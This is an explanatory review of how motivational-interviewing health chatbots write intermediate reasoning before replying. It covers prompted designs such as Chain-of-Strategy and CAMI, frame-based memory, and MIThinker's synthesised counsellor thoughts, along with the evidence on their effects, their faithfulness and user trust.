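# Stated Reasoning in AI Health Conversations That Aim to Change Behaviour: Methods, Faithfulness and Trust

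## What does it mean for a health chatbot to reason before it replies?

A health chatbot is a program that holds written conversations with people about their health. Many answer questions about symptoms or medicines. Others try to help people change their behaviour, such as by quitting smoking, drinking less, exercising or accepting a vaccine. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a system that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. In the simplest design, the model reads the conversation and writes its reply straight away. In some newer designs, it first writes a separate intermediate text, where it may name the person's motives, describe what they are torn about, or choose a counselling move for the next turn.

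Designers hope this extra text will improve the reply and give people a readable account of where it came from. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) offers both as reasons for training a small model to write such steps. The two hopes are independent, so a step could improve the conversation and still be a poor guide to why the model wrote what it did.

### One smoker, two replies

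Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he knows he should stop smoking, but that a cigarette is his only break in the day. A model that replies without reasoning first might write, "Smoking seriously harms your heart and lungs, and quitting is the best thing you can do for your health. Try nicotine gum, and go for a short walk when you want a cigarette." The advice is sound, but he already knows he should stop, and the reply doesn't address what he said about his break.

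Now suppose the model first writes, "He already accepts that he should stop, but he is afraid of losing the break. He is arguing with himself, so another argument for quitting probably won't help. I should reflect both sides, then ask for his own reasons." It might then reply, "That cigarette is the one moment of the day that's yours, and you also think you should stop. What makes you think so?"

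The exchange is invented, but the step has the usual elements: a motive, a description of the man's ambivalence and a strategy, meaning the type of counselling move to make next. Identifying the motive requires theory of mind, the psychologists' term for inferring another person's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. Systems differ in how much of this inference they require. Chain-of-Strategy, a prompting method, has the model choose a strategy, while the steps in Yang and colleagues' system also cover the client's state of mind.

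Human counsellors do something similar in their heads. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for addiction counsellors, advises them to form a silent guess about what a client means before answering. If a client says he drinks because he is lonely, the counsellor considers whether "lonely" means he lost his spouse or has trouble making friends, weighs that against the rest of the conversation, and offers the best guess as a statement. The client's reaction shows whether the guess was right. A chatbot that reasons before it replies writes this kind of guess down as an intermediate step.

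### The counselling style behind the second reply

The second reply follows motivational interviewing (MI), a style of counselling that helps people voice and strengthen their own reasons for change. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, when addiction counsellors in the United States often confronted their clients and attributed any resistance to denial.

MI starts from ambivalence, which Miller and Rollnick (2013) describe in *Motivational Interviewing* as wanting and not wanting something at the same time. They regard it as an ordinary part of changing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than half of smokers are ambivalent.

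An ambivalent person tends to argue both for changing (change talk) and for keeping things as they are (sustain talk), often in one sentence. Our smoker's "I know I should stop" is change talk and "it's my only break" is sustain talk, and the "but" between them is typical. Change talk also varies in strength. "I should stop" expresses a need, while "I'm leaving the packet at home tomorrow" would be a commitment. SAMHSA links stronger commitment talk to better treatment results.

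The second reply opens with a reflection, a statement of what the client said or meant. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases his words, while a complex one adds meaning he did not spell out, as "the one moment of the day that's yours" does. The reply then asks an open question, one that he cannot answer with yes or no. The question "What makes you say that?" invites him to give reasons for stopping, whereas "What do you enjoy about that cigarette?", though also open and friendly, would invite him to list reasons for smoking.

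Many chatbot designers add the stages of change, which come from a separate theory, the transtheoretical model. *Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, by Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, lists six: precontemplation (seeing no problem), contemplation (seeing it but undecided), preparation, action, maintenance and termination. Our smoker is in contemplation. A stage label is convenient in an intermediate step because it gives the model something specific to fill in, but it is not part of MI. Miller and Rollnick's *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* puts the transtheoretical model first on its list, and Miller has since told an online audience that MI counsellors "don't fret over what stage a person is in". Whether a chatbot identifies the right stage is therefore weak evidence of how well it counsels.

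### Drawing out reasons and arguing for a conclusion

Some health chatbots work differently. When a chatbot tries to persuade a hesitant parent to vaccinate a child, its designers have fixed the conclusion in advance, and the chatbot supplies the reasons. An intermediate step would also be different, and might involve identifying the parent's objection and selecting the evidence that best answers it.

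MI also has a direction, since the counsellor hopes the smoker will quit, but the counsellor leaves the smoker to make the case for quitting. Miller and Rollnick give two reasons for this. An ambivalent person already holds the arguments on both sides, and tends to answer with one side when a helper presses the other. People also come to believe what they hear themselves say. A counsellor who argues for quitting can therefore lead the smoker to rehearse, and strengthen, his own case for smoking. Miller and Rollnick call the urge to step in and correct people the righting reflex.

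The evidence for this is limited. Miller and Rollnick describe an exercise in which one person tells another why and how to make a change that the other is unsure about. Perhaps one in 20 of those being told find it helpful, and most feel annoyed, defensive or discouraged. But this is a teaching exercise without a proper control group. SAMHSA cites several studies in which clients who voiced more sustain talk had worse treatment outcomes. The link is real, but people less inclined to change would presumably both talk that way and do worse, whatever the counsellor did.

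The argument also depends on the person already knowing the case for change. This is plausible for smoking, but less so for a parent who has heard something false about a vaccine or has never heard what the disease does. MI allows counsellors to give information, and a good one will often ask permission first, so the two kinds of conversation overlap somewhat. Still, results from one may not hold for the other.

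Some people also say they want a coach to push them. Meywirth and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 25 to 34 about AI coaching for diet and exercise, and one asked for a "very strict" coach. But all eight stressed their autonomy, and one objected to being lectured about soft drinks. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own wider network, so it is weak evidence of how common either wish is.

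### How the step reaches the reply

A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer. The technique's first successes were on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. Developers can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt, or train a model to write a long one every time, which makes it a reasoning model. The intermediate step in the smoker example is a chain of thought used for counselling.

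A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Call the dialogue so far *d*, the intermediate step *z* and the reply *r*. A direct reply is a draw from

p(r | d),

the probability of each possible reply given the dialogue. With an intermediate step there are two draws. The model first samples a step from p(z | d), and then a reply from

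p(r | d, z).

The reasoning step affects the reply because the model reads it before replying. If the step says "reflect both sides", replies that reflect both sides become more likely. One model can write the step and another the reply. Yang and colleagues have a small model write the step, then paste it in square brackets after the client's last message and instruct a larger model to follow it.

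This arrangement does not guarantee that the reasoning step affects the reply. If p(r | d, z) is much the same whatever *z* contains, the step has little effect on the reply, however sensible it looks.

### How researchers score a counselling session

To find out whether a step improves the conversation, researchers need examples of good counselling and a way to score new attempts. Many take their examples from AnnoMI, a public set of 133 transcribed MI sessions. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) built it from training videos on YouTube and Vimeo, and describe it in *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues*. According to the videos' titles and descriptions, 110 sessions demonstrate good MI and 23 demonstrate bad MI. Ten experienced MI practitioners labelled the counsellor's turns as questions, reflections or input (such as information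 or advice), and the client's turns as change, sustain or neutral talk.

The good and bad sessions differ much as the theory predicts. Reflections make up 28% of counsellor turns in the good sessions and 7% in the bad ones, while input makes up 11% and 33%. The contrast is sharpest after sustain talk, to which good counsellors most often respond with a reflection (37%) and bad ones with input (54%). One result fits the theory less neatly, which is that in the bad sessions both sustain talk (23%) and change talk (21%) are more common after input than after any other counsellor behaviour. Wu and colleagues suspect that some clients in bad sessions offer a tepid "yeah, maybe" to end the conversation.

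However, those clients were performing, since AnnoMI consists of staged demonstrations, as *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) emphasises. A performer asked to illustrate bad counselling will know how the client is supposed to react. Wu and colleagues asked their ten annotators whether the dialogues resembled real MI. Of the six who answered, five agreed at least somewhat that the counsellors were realistic, and four that the clients were. This is mildly reassuring about AnnoMI as a model of what counsellors say, but less so as a model of how real smokers respond.

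The usual scores come from coding schemes for human counsellors, such as the one in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015). The table gives four common counts, with the thresholds and AnnoMI averages that Yang and colleagues report.

| Measure | Proficient | Expert | AnnoMI, good sessions | AnnoMI, bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | over 1.0 | over 2.0 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
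| Open questions, as a share of questions | over 50% | over 70% | 52.1% | 16.2% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | over 40% | over 50% | 51.4% | 14.2% |
| MI-consistent turns | over 80% | over 90% | 82.4% | 40.5% |

An MI-consistent turn is one that fits the approach, such as a reflection, rather than one that confronts or lectures. The second reply to the smoker has one complex reflection and one open question, so it would do well on all of these measures except the first, where it scores exactly 1. The first reply contains no reflection.

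Raters also give each session global ratings from 1 to 5. To get a 5 for empathy, the counsellor must grasp what the client means but has not yet said. A counsellor who acts as the expert for most of the session gets a 1 for partnership. Two other ratings cover how well the counsellor encourages change talk and softens sustain talk.

These scores have weaknesses that affect any work built on them. A chatbot could score 100% on open questions by asking only open questions, but the conversation would be exhausting. Even experts find complex reflections hard to identify. On turns where at least one AnnoMI annotator saw a reflection, agreement about its type was only fair. In chatbot studies, software often does the scoring instead of trained people. A high score also shows only that the counsellor behaved like a good MI counsellor, not whether the smoker quits.

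### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the output, whereas plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a reader. The smoker's step is plausible, since a trained counsellor might well agree with it. But if a researcher deletes the step and the model still writes the same reply, the step probably didn't shape the reply, and anyone who reads it as the explanation learns something about good counselling but little about the model. An implausible step can also shape the reply, as when it mentions children the man never brought up and the reply then asks about them.

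Medical researchers have mostly studied the first of these situations by asking whether the stated reasoning is plausible. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the tools for scoring a model's clinical reasoning and found faithfulness the weakest area. They identified only one clinical study that tested whether the stated steps caused the answers, and it used multiple-choice questions. With such questions, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This test is harder to apply to counselling, where a reply's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, and several different replies may be equally good.

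Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system's output, and reliance is acting on that output. The smoker might say in a survey that he doesn't trust chatbots, then buy the nicotine gum that one recommended, or he might rate the chatbot highly and do nothing. A study that measures only self-reported trust can therefore miss what people go on to do.

More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust is higher for right answers and lower for wrong ones. If the smoker believes the chatbot equally when it correctly explains how to use the gum and when it wrongly assures him that the gum is safe with his other medicines, his trust is high but badly calibrated. Acting on the wrong answer would be over-reliance.

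These terms fit some parts of counselling better than others. Questions about drug safety have right answers against which to check the smoker's trust. But when the chatbot suggests that the cigarette is "the one moment of the day that's yours", the smoker himself is the best judge of whether that is right, and a confident, well-phrased guess may influence his answer.

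## How are models prompted to analyse motives and choose a strategy?

A program doesn't need a language model to choose what to tell a reluctant smoker. Anthony Hunter and his colleagues at University College London built automated persuasion systems, which use dialogue to persuade a person of a conclusion, such as that they should join a stop-smoking programme. These systems argue for change, like the vaccine chatbot in the previous section, but they also have to work out what is holding each person back, as does every later design.

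*Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) sorts the relevant beliefs into types, each of which suggests different arguments. A smoker who thinks smoking is cool has a belief about costs, because quitting would mean giving up something cool. A long-term smoker who doesn't know that quitting would still help his heart is wrong about benefits, and learning this might change his mind. A heavy drinker who works in a bar faces an obstacle that more facts about alcohol won't remove.

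*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) uses this kind of model. Its program stores an argument graph, G = (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is the set of attacks between them. For example, if the goal is "join the programme", the argument "quitting will make me anxious about my studies" attacks the goal, and "the programme includes free yoga classes" defends the goal by attacking that worry.

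The graph alone isn't enough to choose an argument. A student who refuses without explaining may expect stress to put him off his food, or may expect to snack and gain weight, and the yoga classes suit the first worry better. So the program also keeps a user model, an estimate of how far the person believes each argument and which concerns matter most to them. It then runs Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many ways the dialogue could continue after each possible move, scoring the results against the user model, and picking the move that scores best. With human participants, this program did better than a baseline that ignored beliefs and concerns.

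In such a program, the account of the person determines the move, because the search computes the move from that account. But someone has to enter every argument in advance. A language model can respond to a smoker who says "it's my only break" even if no designer thought of that reason, but what the model first writes about the smoker only makes some replies more likely than others.

### Choosing the move before the words

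Chain-of-Strategy is the simplest of the language-model designs. *Chain-of-Strategy Planning with LLMs* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) splits each turn into two prompts. The first gives the model the five most recent turns and the definitions of the available strategies, and asks which strategy the counsellor should use next. The model outputs a label or a short list, such as "affirm; closed question". The second prompt repeats the dialogue, adds the chosen label with its definition, and tells the model to write a turn that strictly follows the label, without asking a question unless the label calls for one.

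The intermediate step *z* is therefore only a label for a type of move. It contains nothing about the person's motives, so any analysis of why he smokes has to happen inside the model as it picks the label or writes the reply.

The first version of the study compared three conditions:

- **Standard:** the model sees the dialogue and writes a reply.
- **Strategy-CoS:** the model predicts a strategy and then follows it.
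- **Strategy-GT** (for "ground truth"): the model follows the label that human annotators gave to the real counsellor's next turn.

*Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the published version, describes two prompts, one standard and one "strategy-aligned".

In both versions of the paper, GPT-4's prediction matched the real counsellor's move 50.0% of the time on AnnoMI and 33.6% on BiMISC, a second set of MI conversations. AnnoMI has only three labels here (question, reflection and everything else), so a random guess would be right a third of the time. BiMISC has 16 labels, and one turn can have several. Flan-T5, a much weaker model, came close to GPT-4 on AnnoMI (46.2%) but not on BiMISC (19.1%). The published version also tests GPT-4o after further training on the two datasets, and it reached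 63.6% on AnnoMI and 47.2% on BiMISC.

Some of the mismatches behind these low scores may be reasonable choices, because after most things a client says, a counsellor could either reflect or ask a question. Sun and colleagues therefore asked MI experts (six in the published version, five in the first) to rate how well each strategy fitted the dialogue and MI principles. The experts rated GPT-4's choices significantly higher than the labels for the real counsellors' turns. Part of that preference may come from the labels themselves. In one example, the counsellor's turn was labelled "closed question", while the model proposed "affirm; closed question", which sounds more like good MI whatever the counsellor actually said.

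### Did the strategy improve the reply?

The experts also rated the replies. They agreed more strongly that a strategy had guided the reply when the model had been given one, but this was almost guaranteed because the standard prompt contains no strategy. Their ratings of how well the replies fitted the dialogue and MI principles are more informative. The published version reports that both ratings were significantly higher when the model was given a strategy, whereas the first version described all three prompts as comparably good.

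The automatic scores are weaker evidence. They measure how closely a reply resembles what the real counsellor said, and most rose when the model was given a strategy. But the researchers took that strategy from the label on the counsellor's real reply, so the model had a hint about the reply it was scored against. Even so, GPT-4's score on one measure of shared words rose only from 13.6 to 14.3 on AnnoMI. The strategy had a larger effect on length, shortening GPT-4's replies on that dataset by more than half.

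Laypeople were less impressed when 55 of them rated replies to 200 excerpts for appropriateness, coherence and empathy. Each person saw 14 excerpts. The table gives the average empathy ratings from the published version.

| Source of the reply | AnnoMI | BiMISC |
|---|---|---|
| Human counsellor | 2.92 | 2.87 |
| Vicuna, standard | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| Vicuna, with strategy | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4, standard | 3.94 | 3.99 |
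| GPT-4, with strategy | 3.68 | 3.87 |

The strategy lowered GPT-4's empathy ratings and raised those of Vicuna, a smaller open model. The pattern was the same in the paper's first version, but none of the differences were significant. In the published version, GPT-4's drop is significant. One plausible explanation is that a strategy helps a model that would otherwise struggle and constrains one that already writes warmly.

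The human counsellors were rated lowest by a wide margin, which is a reason to be careful with all these ratings. Their turns are transcribed speech, false starts included, and a model's tidy sentences may seem kinder by comparison.

One excerpt involves a smoker who has cut down to five cigarettes a day and seems content with that. With the standard prompt, the model told him he had found a rhythm that suited him and should "keep doing what works best for you". With the strategy, it praised how he was managing, then asked, "How do you feel about your current smoking pattern", and whether he wanted to change anything. Lay raters gave the first reply 5 for empathy and the second 4, perhaps because people like approval more than questions. By the standards of MI, the second is better because it invites him to voice a reason for change, while the first endorses smoking five cigarettes a day.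 The second reply also shows that the model does not always follow the strategy label, which called for a closed question, whereas "How do you feel" is an open one.

### Taking rules from good sessions

In *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning*, Xie, Majumder and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from expert sessions when to use each strategy, which a label such as "open question" does not specify. Their method, DIIR, produces rules of the form "when the client is hesitant about change, ask open questions to learn more about the concern".

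To learn a rule, DIIR takes one moment from a good session and hides the counsellor's reply. One model writes a reply using the current rule, which starts blank. Another model checks whether this reply resembles the counsellor's. If it doesn't, a third prompt is used to rewrite the rule, and the loop repeats until the two replies match or the attempts run out. The model then writes a short description of the situation so that DIIR can find the rule again. Five dialogues are enough to build the collection of rules.

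In a new conversation, the model describes the client's situation based on the dialogue so far. A search then finds the ten most similar descriptions from other sessions, and the model picks one of the ten accompanying rules to follow. The intermediate step is thus a description and a plain-language instruction, which is more informative than a bare label, though the rule may fit the present client only loosely because it comes from someone else's session.

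Xie and colleagues compared DIIR on AnnoMI with a plain prompt and with three ways of showing the model example dialogues. Compared with the best of these alternatives on each measure, DIIR with GPT-4 reduced moves that conflict with MI from 1.4% to 0.6% and raised the share of questions and reflections from 45.8% to 59.6%, close to the real counsellors' 59.0%. But it far overshot the counsellors' ratio of complex to simple reflections, making 135 complex reflections for every simple one, compared with their 2.3. Xie and colleagues count a higher ratio as better, but a counsellor who almost never repeats what a client said would be tiring to talk to and would make many more guesses that could be wrong.

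Crowd workers then chose between pairs of replies. With GPT-3.5, they preferred DIIR to all three ways of showing examples. With GPT-4, they clearly preferred it only to randomly chosen examples, and they chose it slightly less often than examples from similar situations. So a stronger model may do as well with a few relevant conversations as with a rule that condenses them. Both models are now old, and the advantage of such rules may have shrunk further.

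### Finding the motive

Neither Chain-of-Strategy nor DIIR searches for the reason that would move a particular person. CAMI, an earlier system from the researchers behind MIThinker, does. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, divide each turn among four modules:

1. **State:** the model reads the session and decides whether the client is in precontemplation, contemplation or preparation.
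2. **Topic:** it looks for a subject that might lead the client to voice reasons for change, such as money or family.
3. **Action:** it picks one or two MI strategies.
4. **Response:** it writes the reply. If there are two strategies, it writes one candidate for each and one that combines them, then picks the candidate that best fits the conversation.

CAMI also receives the client's behaviour problem and the goal of the session in advance. Its topics form a three-level tree of five broad subjects (health, economy, relationship, law and education), 14 narrower topics and 59 specific ones. The model first estimates how likely each broad subject is to be the one that matters. After six turns, or once one subject's estimated probability passes 40%, it chooses the most likely one. It can then move down to a more specific topic, across to a neighbouring one, or back up if the client loses interest.

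To test it, Yang and colleagues had counsellor systems talk to language models prompted to play clients. They based 38 client profiles on AnnoMI sessions in which a human counsellor had succeeded, and ran each profile five times. A session counted as a success if the simulated client became more motivated to change by the end.

| Counsellor design | Success with GPT-4o | Success with Llama 3.1 70B |
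|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt describing MI | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| DIIR | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Chain-of-Strategy | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| CAMI without topics | 38.4% | 42.6% |
| CAMI | 53.1% | 51.1% |

The researchers reconstructed the Chain-of-Strategy baseline themselves by removing the state and topic modules from CAMI, so the last three rows show the effect of adding each module. Adding the client's state gained half a percentage point, which is one extra session out of 190. Adding topics gained 14.7 points with GPT-4o and 8.5 with Llama. Most of the benefit came from clients whose motive was not their health, because without the topic module the model talks to everyone about their health. With GPT-4o, success rose from 32.5% to 70.0% on relationship topics and from zero to 23.3% on money, but barely changed for clients motivated by health.

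This seems to be a real weakness of plain prompting, and our smoker would notice it if he cared more about the cost of cigarettes than about his lungs. But the test suits CAMI unusually well, because each simulated client has one designated motive for the counsellor to find, and the topic tree was derived from AnnoMI, the same source as the clients. Real people may have several weak motives, or none that they can name yet.

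GPT-4o named the client's state with 93.3% accuracy, but this result has a similar problem, because another copy of GPT-4o played the client. Getting the stage right also seems to have made little difference to the outcome, given the half-point gain.

CAMI still asked far more questions than it made reflections. With GPT-4o, it made 0.56 reflections per question, less than half the rate in AnnoMI's good sessions. Three raters scored it above Chain-of-Strategy and below good human counsellors on every measure, but the raters were co-authors of the study and saw sessions with only five clients. The next section describes the later MIThinker study, which compares several of these designs again.

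### Helping the client notice the conflict

The smoker already has the kind of reason to change that CAMI looks for, but he also has a reason to keep smoking. The Japanese conference paper *両価性の気づきの促進を重視する動機づけ面接システム* (Kaneko, Ueno and Lee, 2026) adds two strategies to CAMI's 17 to help clients notice this kind of ambivalence. One is the double-sided reflection, which puts both motives in one sentence: "on the one hand you enjoy drinking with friends, on the other you worry about your health". In the other, the system asks the client to imagine the future, for instance where they will be in five years if nothing changes.

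The inputs are the same as CAMI's, except that the model has two more strategies and their definitions to choose from. The model must identify both motives to use the double-sided reflection, so this design comes closer than any other prompted design here to analysing ambivalence directly. Kaneko and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.1 on the same 38 client profiles and counted a session as successful if the simulated client moved from precontemplation to contemplation.

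The additions did not help overall. Success fell from 53.2% with ordinary CAMI to 47.9%, a gap of ten sessions in 190 that could easily be chance. All 11 sessions in which the model asked about the future failed. More encouragingly, among clients whom ordinary CAMI had persuaded in more than 20% but no more than 80% of sessions, success was 64.1% in sessions with a double-sided reflection and 48.2% in sessions without one.

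Kaneko and colleagues suggest that double-sided reflections work best when the reasons on each side are evenly matched, which fits MI theory. But they compared 39 sessions with 56, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The model also chose when to use each strategy, so the sessions differed in other ways. In particular, a session ended as soon as it succeeded, so failing sessions tended to run longer and gave the model more chances to use any given strategy. This bias may explain some of the future question's poor results, and it also makes the double-sided reflection look less effective. Randomly assigning the strategies would be an easy way to settle the question.

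### Keeping a record of what the person said

In the designs described so far, the model mostly works from the transcript and starts afresh each turn. Other designs keep a structured record that grows with the conversation. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) describes a system that stores what the client says in four types of "frames": goals, problems, experiences and plans. A problem frame, for example, has slots for the harm the problem does and for the client's sense that they need to tackle it. At each turn, the model reads the existing frames and the last six messages, then writes an updated set of frames.

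The system then finds similar moments in expert sessions and uses them as examples for writing a strategy. This strategy is more detailed than a Chain-of-Strategy label, giving the intent (such as a question or a reflection), the frames to focus on, and the information to seek from the client. A final prompt turns the strategy into a reply.

Zeng and Nakano tested their system with 192 crowd workers, who each chose a concern of their own and sent at least 20 messages to one of four systems. Annotators labelled the replies by hand and found that no sentences from Zeng and Nakano's system broke MI principles, compared with 5.8% from DIIR and 9.8% from a plain prompt with example dialogues. When the researchers removed the strategy from their system but kept the frames, the figure was 13.7%. So the record of the client's problems did not improve MI adherence by itself, and the model needed an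 explicit plan for using it.

They also analysed 12 simulated CAMI sessions and judged that 18.3% of CAMI's sentences conflicted with MI. In CAMI's own evaluation, software had labelled 96.6% of relevant replies as MI-consistent. The two studies counted different units and used different categories, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the automatic scores.

The participants themselves, however, felt most motivated after talking to the plain prompt with examples, which gave them practical solutions. Zeng and Nakano call this a typical case of over-reliance, but their study tested only whether people liked receiving advice, not whether they followed bad advice. Some participants may have already wanted to change and been looking for a plan, in which case more questions about their reasons would have been unnecessary. In the new system's favour, its users voiced more change talk than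 DIIR's users did, and very little of it came in response to advice. With the plain prompt, about four-fifths of change talk followed advice, and some of that may have been polite agreement, such as "yeah, maybe".

*PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a more detailed record than the other designs. It is built for the early, exploratory part of counselling in Korean, where people bring all sorts of personal worries, so its results apply only indirectly to quitting smoking. The model extracts signs of distorted thinking, such as expecting the worst, from each message. It then fills six slots: the problem, what made the person vulnerable to it, what set it off, what keeps it going, what protects them and how it affects daily life. Finally, it infers the person's beliefs and desires, and what they need from the next turn, which makes PsyProbe the most explicit attempt at theory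 of mind among these designs.

A two-stage planner uses this record. It first picks two MI moves, with a brief rationale, and then expands them into a plan with a goal, points to cover and notes on tone. Other prompts tell the model to suggest questions about empty slots, draft a reply, criticise the draft and revise it.

Twenty-seven people each discussed the same worry with PsyProbe, with a GPT model prompted to be empathetic, and with a human counsellor. Their willingness to continue averaged 1.19 out of 2 for PsyProbe, 0.33 for the GPT model and 1.59 for the human. Empathy ratings were similar for PsyProbe (3.84) and the GPT model (3.77), and higher for the human (4.52). The counsellor rated PsyProbe's understanding of the core issue at 3.37 out of 5 and the GPT model's at 1.15. This difference is large, but the counsellor was the only rater and had also conducted the human sessions.

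The planner may have contributed little. When Park and colleagues removed it, the word overlap between the system's replies and the human counsellor's stayed at 0.228, whereas removing the user-state model lowered it to 0.218. They note that word overlap is a crude measure, and all these differences are tiny. Still, Zeng and Nakano found the reverse: the plan mattered more in their system than the record did. This is probably partly because the two systems have different aims, since avoiding unwanted advice depends on choosing the right kind of move, while understanding a worry depends on remembering what the person said about it.

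### The smoker in two designs

The table shows what a model might write for the smoker from the previous section under two of these designs. The entries are invented but follow each design's format.

| | Chain-of-Strategy | Multi-frame state |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the person | None | Goal: stop smoking. Problem: relies on cigarettes for his only break. Need to improve: says he should |
| Plan for the turn | Complex reflection; open question | Question, focusing on the problem, to learn why he feels he should stop |
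| Possible reply | "That cigarette is your one moment of peace, and part of you wants to stop. What makes you want to?" | "You've said you should stop. What makes you feel that way?" |

The replies are similar, but the intermediate steps would be useful to different people. A supervisor reading the Chain-of-Strategy label could check whether the model had picked a suitable move, but not how it had understood the man. The frames would show a misunderstanding, for example if they recorded that he smoked because of stress at work. They could also help the model return to his break ten turns later, when it would be outside Chain-of-Strategy's five-turn window.

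However, none of the four types is meant for reasons to keep smoking, so the frames record the break, which the smoker values, as part of the problem. A model that reads this record may treat the break as something to fix. Chain-of-Strategy says less about his motives, so there is less that can be wrong, and in this case its reply happens to reflect his ambivalence better.

### Delay and inherited errors

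Each extra module usually adds another call to a language model, which takes time. When CAMI uses two strategies, it needs at least seven calls: one each for the state, topic and strategy, three for the candidate replies and one to choose among them. Zeng and Nakano measured an average of more than 28 seconds per CAMI reply. They had set a limit of about 10 seconds for their live study, and left CAMI out partly for this reason. PsyProbe's designers also name delay as an obstacle to real use. Faster models will shorten the wait, but a direct reply will still be quicker on the same hardware, and a smoker with a craving may not want to wait even 10 seconds.

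Errors are harder to deal with because they can build up from one module to the next. If four modules were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all four would be right in only about 66% of turns (0.9⁴). This somewhat overstates the danger, because several moves are usually acceptable and later modules can still see the conversation. CAMI picks among candidate replies by how well they fit the dialogue, so it has a chance to drop a bad one. Chain-of-Strategy has no such check, and its second prompt tells the model to follow the label from the first strictly, even if the label is a bad choice. Yang and colleagues say they have not studied how errors build up across CAMI's steps.

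Zeng and Nakano made two repairs to their prompt chain. The model sometimes dropped old frames or added duplicates when it updated the record, so they wrote a separate step that merges its changes into the previous version. It also produced contradictory strategies, such as planning to summarise while seeking new information, so they added rules to the final prompt about which part takes priority.

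Repairs like these catch errors in structure but not misreadings of the person. A misreading does more damage in a system with a memory, because a wrong entry in a record can shape every later reply, while a wrong label in Chain-of-Strategy affects one. PsyProbe reduces the risk by requiring evidence from the person's own words before it fills a slot, and by marking anything it has inferred. But it keeps an entry unchanged until new evidence arrives, so a client who doesn't correct a wrong guess could spend the whole session answering questions about it.

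## How can a model be trained to write a counsellor's thoughts?

In the prompted designs in the previous section, a general-purpose model works out at every turn what the client wants and which move to make next. Training a small model on many examples of what a counsellor might be thinking can do some of this work in advance. The trained model then writes the whole assessment in one call, instead of the long series of calls that CAMI uses.

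The hard part is finding examples of counsellors' thoughts to train the model on. A transcript records what a counsellor said to a smoker, and annotators can label it as a reflection or a question, but nobody wrote down what the counsellor was thinking. Researchers have therefore used language models to write the missing thoughts.

### Inventing the thoughts and the replies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ESCoT*, built an early dataset of this kind for emotional support, which aims to comfort someone in distress rather than change a habit. ChatGPT wrote the conversations and then the reasoning behind one reply in each. The reasoning covers the person's emotion, what triggered it, how the person sees the situation, and why the supporter chose a particular strategy. The researchers corrected this reasoning by hand, which limited the dataset to 1,708 conversations.

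They then trained versions of Llama 2 to write all, part or none of this reasoning before the reply. Three annotators rated a sample of 50 replies on a scale from 0 to 2. Empathy averaged 1.71 with the full reasoning and 1.42 with none. A model that wrote only the reason for its strategy scored 1.40 for empathy and was less coherent than the model that replied directly (1.44 against 1.63). So a strategy may be of little use without some account of the person, although the sample was small and the annotators' agreement was only fair.

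Hu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Empathy*, used automatic checks instead of hand correction and produced 19,302 conversations. They started from Reddit posts about mental health and client messages in two existing counselling datasets. For each client message, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote a line of reasoning and a reply together. A second model removed pairs in which the reasoning was incomplete, ignored the conversation, used no recognised clinical framework or did not match the reply. They then trained a single model, PsyLLM, on the remaining pairs to write both the reasoning and the reply.

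PsyLLM scored higher than the comparison models on a benchmark its developers had designed themselves. But its reasoning draws on diagnostic manuals, which are more useful for recognising depression than for helping a smoker who is unsure about quitting. It also learned from replies DeepSeek's model wrote, so it could have picked up that model's habits as well as any counselling skill.

### Working backwards from a real reply

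MIThinker's training dataset, AugR1-MI, starts from what human counsellors said. Yang and colleagues took the 110 good sessions in AnnoMI and left out greetings and very short turns. They paired each remaining counsellor turn with the conversation up to that point, which gave 2,322 pairs. They used 90 sessions for training and the other 20 for validation and testing.

For each pair, a strong language model sees the conversation, the counsellor's real reply and the label for its strategy. Its task is to write, in the counsellor's voice, the thoughts that would have led to that reply. Each thought covers six things:

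- **Belief:** what the client believes about the behaviour, including their stage of change.
- **Desire:** what the client wants right now, and whether they are voicing change talk, sustain talk or a mixture.
- **Intention:** what the client is trying to do by saying this, such as inform, downplay or resist.
- **Emotion:** one word from a list of 11, with a reason.
- **Trust:** how guarded or open the client seems, on a five-point scale.
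- **MI reasoning:** which phase of MI to focus on next, and why the chosen strategy fits.

Different thoughts can lead to the same reply, so the model writes 20 for each turn. GPT-4o then replies to the client with and without each thought. If the reply with the thought is closer in meaning to the counsellor's actual reply, according to a standard measure of sentence similarity, the thought goes into the dataset. If not, a model criticises the thought and rewrites it, up to five times. This process yielded 31,444 thoughts, or 13 to 14 per turn. They average 303 tokens, while the counsellors' replies average 28.

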